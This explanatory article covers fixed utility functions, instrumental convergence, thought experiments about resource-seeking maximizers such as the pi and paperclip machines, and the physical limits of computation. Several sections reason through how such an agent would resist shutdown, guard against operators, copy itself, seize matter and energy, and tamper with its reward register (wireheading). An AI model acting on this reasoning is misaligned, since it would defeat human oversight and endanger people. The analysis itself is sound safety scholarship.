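# How a fixed utility function shapes an agent's behaviour and use of resources

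## What does it mean for an agent to have a fixed utility function?

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their actions will lead to. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use them to work out what a machine would do if it made all its choices according to a single, unchanging utility function. For a simple example, take a machine whose only goal is to carry out as much computation as possible. Its utility function could be the total number of operations, the elementary steps of a calculation, that computers ever perform.

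Much of the current discussion of such machines goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system, even one built to play chess, would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro's 2008 papers with opening the topic and framed his own account around two general theses about intelligence and goals.

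### Choosing by expected utility

In decision theory an outcome is a way things could turn out that matters to the agent for its own sake. An action usually has several possible outcomes, so the agent needs some way to score the action itself. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer is an agent that always takes an action with the highest expected utility:

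$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, and "arg max" selects the action with the largest sum. If several actions tie, the agent may choose any of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The table gives the result under two utility functions, $U$ and $U'$.

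| Action and utility function | Utility if it rains (0.6) | Utility if it stays dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella, $U$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home, $U$ | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Take the umbrella, $U'$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it at home, $U'$ | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The walker takes the umbrella under $U$ but leaves it under $U'$. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and both functions rank staying dry with free hands first, staying dry with an umbrella to carry second, and getting wet last. Only the gaps between the outcomes differ. Under $U$, getting wet is 5 units worse than carrying the umbrella, while under $U'$ it is 2 units worse. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to settle a choice under uncertainty.

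Only $U$ is fixed, and the agent's probabilities should change as it learns. If a new forecast lowers the chance of rain to 0.4, the expected utility is 6 for leaving the umbrella and 5 for taking it, so the walker leaves it behind even though their preferences haven't changed. An agent with a fixed utility function can therefore behave very differently from one day to the next. The agent also need not be selfish or pleasure-seeking, since $U$ can give its highest numbers to other people's welfare, or to something nobody would enjoy, such as a long calculation.

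### Where the numbers come from

It may seem arbitrary to put numbers on preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered that worry in 1944 with a theorem about choices between lotteries, a lottery being any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They began with preferences and imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
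- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing, C, into both.

An agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

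The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent ranks Cardiff as the best of three holidays, Bangkok second and Amsterdam worst, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The values for Amsterdam and Cardiff are arbitrary as long as Cardiff's is higher, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff describe the same preferences equally well.

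Replacing $U$ with any function $U' = aU + b$, where $a$ is greater than zero, leaves the agent's ranking of actions unchanged. This is because the probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to one, so every expected utility changes from $E$ to $aE + b$. Utilities are therefore fixed only up to scale and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A utility of 10 means nothing in isolation, and doubling all of an agent's utilities does not make it twice as determined. Comparing one agent's units with another's is also meaningless without further assumptions.

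Each axiom has some appeal, but most have well-known problem cases. An agent that breaks transitivity by preferring B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people reject that, though they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle that challenges independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is the first with the same 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so no utility function over sums of money produces both choices. Whether a rational or highly capable agent must satisfy the axioms is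 still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the main challenges.

The theorem shows that a utility function can describe certain preferences, but not that the agent contains such a function and uses it to make choices. The computing machine, by contrast, is stipulated to have a utility function built into its design, which it uses to choose its actions.

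### Why the function must leave things out

Every agent has a utility function if that function may depend on anything. Daniel Dewey, who works on the theory of AI agents, gave a construction in 2011 that shows this. It assigns utility 1 to a history in which every action matches what the agent would do at that point, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximizes utility by doing what it already does. The construction works for a thermostat and for a rock. It even works, after the fact, for a robot that twitches at random, because one can assign the highest utility to the exact sequence of twitches that took place. Following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, AI Impacts concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherent preferences are consistent with any behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes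 that expected utility trivially describes any behaviour when it applies to histories of actions.

Decision theorists met the same difficulty with human beings. Someone who pays to trade A for B, B for C, and C for A violates transitivity only if the final A is the same option as the first. If the final A is instead described as "A, after a turn with C", the inconsistency disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that expected utility theory becomes vacuous as a standard of rationality when options are described this finely. Its defenders can restrict which differences between outcomes count, or accept the result and use the theory only to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires.

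To predict an agent from its utility function, one has to restrict what the function can depend on. Dewey's function is useless for prediction because writing it down requires already knowing everything the agent will do. A function that counts total operations performed does allow predictions. It scores a history only by its total, so a machine that chooses a sure plan for a million operations over a sure plan for a trillion is not maximizing it. One common restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time. This is slightly too strict for the operations example, where earlier operations also count, unless the state includes a running total. The essential requirement is that the agent's actions affect the score only through a limited set of effects that one can name in advance.

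In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how useful a utility function is for predicting an agent's behaviour. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. They model mice that pursue cheese with varying skill, pick the model that best predicts the real mouse, and score how much better it predicts than a coin toss. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utility of cheese leaves these scores unchanged, as it should. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69, so the score measures how well cheese explains the mouse's movements, not whether the mouse likes it.

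Someone using this measurement still has to decide beforehand what the utility may depend on, because Dewey's function would give the maximum score to any agent that behaves without randomness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the related objection that, without some qualification, the behavioural definition counts any agent as directed towards things it cannot influence, so a stone might count as craving cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is zero whenever a system's decisions have no effect on the utility in question, which probably answers the stone example, though the 2025 paper goes on to vary it.

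### Final goals, instrumental goals and reward

An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake, as given by its utility function. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For the computing machine, running operations is a final goal and getting electricity is an instrumental one. If the machine found a way to run more operations on less electricity, it would immediately stop seeking the surplus electricity, because $U$ has no term for electricity. Instrumental goals can change like this whenever the agent gets new information, even though its utility function stays the same.

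A utility function is different from a reward signal, though people often confuse the two. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training software, the software receives a number called the reward after it acts, and training favours behaviour that brings in more reward. Omohundro illustrates the difference with a chess robot that has an internal register recording how many games it has won. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, its best plan is to raise that number directly instead of playing chess. This is called wireheading, which means raising the signal that measures success without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. But the robot gains nothing by tampering with the register if its utility is the number of games it actually wins. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction between agents whose only goal is to maximize expected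 reward and agents whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs.

The second kind of agent is harder to specify. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) points out that all the information an agent has about an outcome comes from its own actions and observations. To score the world rather than the register, the agent needs a model that infers the state of the world from the register.

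### Benefits that come later

Many goals pay out over time, and an agent may care less about a benefit the later it comes. The usual way to express this is to multiply the utility of each later step by a further power of a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V_t = \sum_{i \geq 0} \gamma^{\,i}\, u_{t+i}$$

Here $u_{t+i}$ is the utility that arrives $i$ steps from now, and $V_t$ is the value of the whole future from time $t$, which replaces $U$ in the choice rule. Hibbard introduces the formula with the example of a company's profits, where a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today because today's dollar can earn interest. He calls $\gamma$ the discount rate, but it is more usually called the discount factor. The discount rate is then the $r$ in $\gamma = 1/(1+r)$, the rate at which a benefit's value to the agent falls with delay.

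Small differences in the discount factor $\gamma$ can change an agent's choices. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of utility now or 2 units after ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later offer is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent takes the single unit now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth about 1.81, so the agent waits. At $\gamma = 1$, there is no discounting, and a unit of utility in a billion years counts as much as one today. Total utility can then be infinite if the future has no end. Any $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the total finite as long as the utility of each step stays below some fixed limit.

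To plan with this formula, the agent works through a tree of possible futures. In Hibbard's version, the value of a situation is the utility it brings now plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the situations it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. He compares the procedure to chess, with the environment as the other player.

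### Two theses about intelligence and goals

None of these definitions limits what $U$ may favour. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they intend.

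Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals because reaching them would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist, and he points out that people file tax returns without any drive to do so.

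## What would an agent do if its only goal were to compute as much as possible?

Most discussions of this question start with a thought experiment, which is to work out what a machine would do if it planned very well and had one harmless-sounding goal. In the three best-known examples, the goal is to prove a theorem, calculate digits of pi or make paperclips.

### A theorem, a number and a paperclip

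The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested that a program designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report his suggestion in their AI textbook. In a later version, LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and humanity dies in the process. That entry attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

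Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines a 2014 passage in which Bostrom argued that even an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats. People might be among those threats, and their bodies are certainly physical resources.

The paperclip maximizer dates from 2003, when both Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about it. In Bostrom's later version, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. He meant this as an illustration, not a forecast, but he argues that an AI with a similarly simple goal, such as counting grains of sand or calculating pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

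The paperclip maximizer would use matter mainly as raw material for paperclips. Minsky's machine and the agent that maximizes computation would both use it for computing, but only Minsky's machine has a task it can finish.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It runs to 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later, Lean's users certified that the proof was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann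 Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted it.

Minsky's machine needed the Earth because ordinary computers would not be enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it with ordinary computers. Their proof took far less computing power than a planet-sized machine would provide, although Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's he used, as Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The proof also relied heavily on new ideas. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and steered Claude towards the right analogy, after which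 Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

This removes the example's factual premise but leaves its reasoning mostly intact. An agent decides how much computing power to gather based on what it expects to need, and most people expected this problem to be much harder. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that days before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus had a central estimate of 2035 for when the hypothesis would be settled. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. A maximizer that shared those beliefs could have had reason to build far more computers than the proof required.

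The proof also did not test Minsky's machine, because nobody had built an agent with that theorem as its only final goal and left it to find its own means. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. A person chose the problem, directed the search and decided when to stop.

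Computing digits of pi is a more durable example than proving the Riemann hypothesis because there is always another digit to compute. Another open problem could replace the Riemann hypothesis, such as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, but it may be resolved soon too. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, real-money prediction markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%.

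### From digits of pi to a plan

Suppose a machine's utility is the number of digits of pi that it ever calculates correctly, counting each position once. In *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, Yee and Kondo describe a record run from 2013 that took 94 days and needed 60.2 tebibytes (about 66 trillion bytes) of disk space. If their computer drew one kilowatt throughout, it used about 2,260 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Other teams have since calculated many more digits, but this run shows that time, storage and energy would limit the machine's utility.

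Better methods are the obvious place to begin, since they take few resources and bring the machine into conflict with nobody. Yee and Kondo's previous record, 10 trillion digits of pi, had taken 371 days. With improved software and two more years of progress in hardware, they calculated nearly five times as many digits per day. But the room for improvement is limited, because the running time of the best known algorithms already grows only slightly faster than the number of digits, and any algorithm has to write the digits out. Even if a clever idea could replace a vast search for a proof, a trillion new digits would still need storage.

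The machine would soon need more hardware. Yee and Kondo chose not to attempt 20 trillion digits of pi because of the disk space it would take. Their run used about 5.5 bytes of disk per digit. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁴ digits would take about 270 billion drives of 20 terabytes each, or more than 30 for every person alive. To make and run that many drives, the machine would need factories, mines to supply them, and power stations.

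The agent would also need to protect its work. Hard-drive errors stopped the 2013 run five times, and the team had to fix a software bug before it could continue. The team also kept backups of partial results, which took up still more disk space. An agent that expects to lose digits to a disk failure has reason to make backups, and for the same reason it would guard against a power cut or an operator who plans to switch it off. It may not need to protect any particular computer, though, because, as Bostrom observes, software agents can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves.

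The last step is to expand. If the total has no deadline or ceiling, a computer that helps build two more adds more to it than one that starts on the digits at once. The same is true of the two new computers, until the machine runs short of matter, energy or time. Physics sets those limits, which also affect when the machine should spend its energy.

Each step depends on the machine's circumstances as well as its goal. A program on one rented server, with engineers watching it, would probably get more digits by doing its job well and earning a larger budget than by trying to seize a power station. The machine would attempt a plan on the scale of the Earth only if it could carry it out and expected to gain more digits than it risked losing.

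### Goals that sound alike

Small changes in the wording of a goal can greatly change this plan. The table compares five goals that someone might casually describe as "computing a lot".

| Goal | Plan it favours | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|
| Prove one theorem | Gather whatever makes a proof more likely or quicker | With a proof, apart from any remaining doubt about it |
| Most digits of pi by a deadline | Build more computers while there is time to benefit from them, then calculate | At the deadline |
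| Most digits of pi ever | Expand first and calculate later | When usable energy runs out |
| Most operations of any kind | Fill all available matter with the cheapest possible switches | When usable energy runs out |
| Keep calculating without a break | Run one very reliable calculator with spare parts and a reserve of energy | At the first interruption |

With a deadline, one can work out when building is worthwhile. Suppose a machine can start calculating now, or spend $d$ days building hardware that is $k$ times as fast and calculate nothing in the meantime. With $T$ days left, building first gives more digits when

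$$k\,(T - d) > T, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad T > \frac{k\,d}{k-1}.$$

If a machine computes at the average pace of the 2013 run, about 0.129 trillion digits a day, and hardware ten times as fast takes 30 days to build, then building first produces more digits only if more than 33⅓ days remain. With 94 days left, building first gives about 82 trillion digits instead of 12.1 trillion. With 31 days left, it gives 1.3 trillion instead of 4 trillion, so the machine should start computing at once. A difference of a few days can therefore lead two machines with the same kind of goal to behave in opposite ways.

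Gallow gives a similar everyday example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. The agent has no reason to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the milk.

The goal of calculating without a break can also rule out gathering matter, but for a different reason. If the machine can't calculate and collect matter at the same time, it would have to pause its calculation to collect, which defeats the goal. A machine with two processors could keep one on the calculation and use the other to look for spare parts, and it would have some reason to do so, since any single computer eventually wears out. But it has no reason to calculate faster. One digit an hour satisfies the goal as well as a trillion, so a slow calculator with a large battery may serve the goal better than a supercomputer.

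The two goals about pi are also ambiguous, because "most digits" could count each digit of pi once or every time the machine calculates it. If repeats count, the machine could calculate the first thousand digits over and over on billions of small computers that need hardly any storage. Otherwise, it needs a huge memory that works as a single unit.

### What counts as computation?

The fourth goal in the table, the most operations of any kind, counts everything, but most of these problems recur in defining "operation". If every flip of a switch counts, a maximizer will make the smallest switches it can, using the fewest resources for each, and turn them on and off. It will not run climate models or search for proofs, even if the people who built it hoped for something more interesting, because its utility function gives no extra value to interesting computations.

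A looser definition of computation may leave the agent with very little to do. The atoms in a stone change state all the time, and someone with enough freedom in labelling those states can match them to the steps of almost any program. If such matches count, every stone already computes an enormous amount. The designers can exclude the stone by requiring the right response to different inputs. A pocket calculator passes because it would have shown 9 if someone had entered 4 + 5 instead of 2 + 2. The stone fails because its labels fit only the one history that took place. Even with this rule, the designers have to decide how large an operation is and whether a failed one counts.

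In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark raised the general problem of defining a final goal precisely. In physics, everything is an arrangement of elementary particles, so a precise goal has to determine which arrangements are better than others. People give each other instructions using shared words such as "life" or "meaning", but nobody knows how to define those words in terms of particles. A machine that keeps learning will encounter arrangements its designers never imagined, and its utility function must still assign each of them a number.

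Computation is a useful leading example partly because it is easier than "a good life" to define for every arrangement of matter. But such a definition may not capture what was intended. Switch flips can be counted in any arrangement of matter, for example, but an agent that maximized that count would fill the sky with blinking switches.

A more ambitious proposal, posted on an online forum, was that a superintelligent machine should maximize logical depth relative to human history. Logical depth, a measure introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, is roughly the time an object's shortest program takes to produce it. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million random coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program contains the full list and just prints it. An object is deep if it has a short description but producing it from that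 description takes a long calculation. In the relative version, the program also receives a record of human history as input, so the score depends on how much calculation it takes to get from that record to the later state of the universe.

If computation is measured by the logical depth of the machine's final state, roughly the time a short program would need to produce it, the machine gains almost nothing from blinking switches or from repeating one calculation a trillion times. A short program could do the calculation once and copy the result. The machine also has to keep its results, because a calculation that leaves no trace doesn't make the final state any deeper.

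The proposal still has serious faults. No general procedure can find the shortest program for an object, so the machine could not calculate its score exactly. It would have to maximize an estimate, which might introduce other problems. The link to humanity is also weak, because a program given human history as input need not use it. A universe full of deep calculations unrelated to people could score very well. Even a calculation that did use human history would need only the record, not living people. The proposal improves the definition of worthwhile computation but gives the machine no reason to leave anyone alive.

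### Would any ambitious agent want a vast computer?

An agent can also seek computation as a means to a different final goal. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would be motivated to break into other computers once it learned about the internet, because running programs on them could improve its play.

This argument extends to every ambitious goal. An agent that wants to change a large part of the world has an enormous number of possible plans, some far better than others. More computing power lets it compare more plans and predict their effects in more detail. Even a slightly better plan makes a large difference at that scale, so the agent should want a vast computer just to decide what to do.

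The argument is sound up to a point, and a simple model shows where the point lies. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has $R$ units of energy. It spends $C$ units on planning and the rest on manufacturing, and the quality of its plan rises with $C$ towards a maximum of 1:

$$\text{paperclips} \;\propto\; (R - C)\,\frac{C}{C+1}.$$

One unit of planning gives a plan half as good as the best possible one. If the agent has $R$ units of energy, it computes the most by using $C = \sqrt{R+1} - 1$ of them on planning. With a million units, it should use about 1,000 on planning, or 0.1% of the total. With a trillion, it should use about a million, or 0.0001%. As the available energy grows, the amount used on planning also grows, so it may be right to call it "vast", but its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

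Other assumptions about planning give other answers. If the quality of the plan grew without limit, in proportion to $C^{0.1}$, the agent should spend about 9% of its energy on planning, however much it had. If the problem were noughts and crosses, a modest computer could find perfect play, so a larger one would add nothing. Extra computing power also does little for an agent that lacks information. To find out what lies under a mountain, for example, it may need a drill more than a better processor.

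Gallow argues more generally that a resource can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth to Gallow, and the attempt would probably fail. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so one can't know that the drawbacks are small without assuming something about the agent's desires. That answer works against a claim about all possible agents, but it is weaker when the goal is known. For a paperclip maximizer, the only drawback is losing paperclips. It could recover some of the material in its computers by melting them down when it had finished planning, though not the energy or time it had used.

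Bostrom's claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* was narrower than the general argument. He said that an agent would place very high value on improving its own thinking at least in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage. In other cases, the value of more thinking depends on how hard the agent's problem is and how long it can wait.

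When the pi machine plans, it uses operations that could have computed digits. A machine whose goal is to perform as many operations as possible, of any kind, hardly faces this trade-off, because planning operations count towards its total. Planning lowers that total only if it uses more energy per operation than flipping the machine's most efficient switches, or if it delays the building of more computers.

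## How much could such an agent compute, and when would it spend its energy?

A machine that counts every operation still has to pay for them in energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the lowest possible price of one basic operation, erasing a bit. When a computer resets a bit that might hold 0 or 1, two possible states of its memory become one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states of the world into one, so the lost distinction has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings, which measures how many microscopic arrangements they could be in. If the surroundings are at temperature $T$, the computer must release at least this much heat for each bit:

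$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. This is the Landauer limit. It is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits at lower temperatures.

| Temperature of the surroundings | Least energy to erase one bit | Bits that one joule can erase |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
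| 3 K (roughly the sky today) | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K (the universe after it stops cooling) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

The sky gets its temperature from the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. The final temperature comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

An agent can't reach the lower energy requirement early by refrigerating its computers. If it erases a bit in a cold chamber and pumps the heat out to warmer surroundings, the erasure and pumping together take at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings, as Gurses (2026) explains in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. Present hardware uses far more energy than the minimum anyway. By Gurses's figures, a fast logic gate in 2023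 used 0.65 femtojoules (0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per switch, more than 200,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

### Computing without erasing

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and there is no minimum energy it must use. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and the input can't be recovered from the 0 alone.

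In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without such losses. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs every step backwards until its working memory is as it was at the start. In principle, it then needs energy only to set up the input and to prepare blank memory for the answer.

Real components also make errors. Heat can flip a bit at random, and although an error-correcting code can find and repair it, the computer is left with a random record of what went wrong. Erasing that record so the memory can be reused takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy per error. If one operation in 10¹⁵ fails, the computer needs about one erasure per 10¹⁵ operations. This takes far less energy than erasing a bit at every operation, but a finite supply of energy still allows only a finite number of operations.

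Speed has a price too. Bennett returned to the subject with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019). They note that driving a reversible computer forward causes a kind of friction, whose cost per operation falls in proportion to the time each operation takes. But if errors occur at a steady rate, slower operations leave more time for them. Let $\tau$ be the time per operation, $a$ the strength of the friction and $r$ the error rate. The entropy produced per operation is then

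$$s = \frac{a}{\tau} + r\tau,$$

which is smallest at $\tau = \sqrt{a/r}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{ar}$. A computer with a hundredth of the error rate should run ten times more slowly, and each operation will then cost a tenth as much. An agent that wants a large total and doesn't mind when it gets it should therefore build very reliable computers and run them slowly.

### Limits for a kilogram and for a universe

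Energy limits a computer's speed even if the computer wastes none of it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy $E$ can pass through at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ distinguishable states per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a one-kilogram computer and got a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change this maximum, since each one then runs more slowly.

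Lloyd's figure assumes that all of the computer's mass is available as energy for logic and that someone has complete control over it. With all its memory in use, the machine would resemble a plasma at about 600 million kelvins. To remove its errors, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun, and that would be enough only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ failed. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores bits on atomic nuclei, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

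In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same theorem to all the matter within the cosmic horizon. He found that if every particle had been part of a computer since the Big Bang, that computer could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits.

For an agent making plans, the future total matters more. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimated it for a universe in which constant dark energy accelerates the expansion. They imagine self-replicating machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the horizon never arrives, so only an eighth of the volume is usable. The expansion also stretches the radiation that does arrive, leaving on average an eighth of its energy. The agent receives about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing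 this by $kT\ln 2$ at the final temperature gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

That is close to Lloyd's number, but Lloyd counts every change of state, including reversible ones that use up no energy, while Krauss and Starkman count bits that the agent must use energy to process. Gurses gets a looser limit of about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations from the total entropy that the horizon can hold. This limit applies whether the agent disposes of its entropy as heat or puts it into orderly matter.

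An agent can run out of memory before it runs out of energy. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter in a supercluster, a very large group of galaxies, could store about 10⁶⁹ bits. A machine that keeps every digit of pi it calculates would fill this memory after about 3 × 10⁶⁸ digits. Writing them at the sky's present temperature would take about 3 × 10⁴⁶ joules, the energy in a sixth of the Sun's mass. The machine would fill its memory long before it used up its energy, so it would gain little if erasing bits took less energy in the future.

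### Gather first, then wait

Because the sky is getting colder, an agent that is short of energy could save it for later. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this plan as an explanation for why astronomers see no aliens. They suggest that advanced civilizations may have collected their resources long ago and be "aestivating", or sleeping through a hot season, until the universe is colder. Their reasoning applies to any agent that wants to maximize computation.

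As the universe expands, the temperature of the background radiation falls exponentially, as $T(t) = T_0 e^{-Ht}$, where $H$ is the long-run rate of expansion. The temperature of the sky levels off above zero because the horizon of an accelerating universe emits faint radiation at a constant temperature. The sky reaches that temperature in about 1.4 × 10¹² years. Each joule can then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that point, would power about a hundred times as many erasures as the whole observable universe would now.

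The agent can't put off gathering matter, since the expansion of the universe keeps carrying it out of reach. It also has to guard what it has gathered, though some losses are small enough to ignore. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so an agent that can turn any matter into energy has little reason to put out the stars. An agent that can only use fusion, which releases about 0.7% of the fuel's mass as energy, would lose roughly a tenth of its usable energy by letting them burn.

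The full gain of 10³⁰ is probably out of reach, because the agent's own waste heat keeps it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization the size of a supercluster that must use up its ordinary matter within 10³³ years, before protons decay. Its temperature would be 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. The Landauer formula then gives a gain of about 400,000 over computing at the present sky's temperature. To approach 10³⁰, the civilization would have to work so slowly that it took 10¹⁷ years to radiate the heat from a single erased bit.

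### One bit for one bit

Bennett and colleagues argue that an agent loses nothing by computing now. In their view, the 2017 paper tacitly assumes that the agent's fuel can supply work but can't absorb entropy, so the entropy from every erasure has to go into the sky. They built a model with this kind of fuel and confirmed that an agent in it benefits from waiting. But the universe today is full of matter far from equilibrium, with hot things near cold things, which can absorb an enormous amount of entropy.

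The name for this unused capacity is negentropy. It is the difference between a system's entropy $S$ and the highest entropy $S_{\max}$ it could have with the same energy. The number of bits an agent can erase with it is

$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{k\ln 2}.$$

The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula. An agent with one kilogram of water at 350 K and another at 290 K can run an ideal engine between them to power erasures, putting the resulting entropy back into the water until both are at 320 K. This erases about 3.9 × 10²⁴ bits, whether the sky is at 3 K or 10⁻³⁰ K. The energy stays in the water, and the agent can still use it when the sky is colder.

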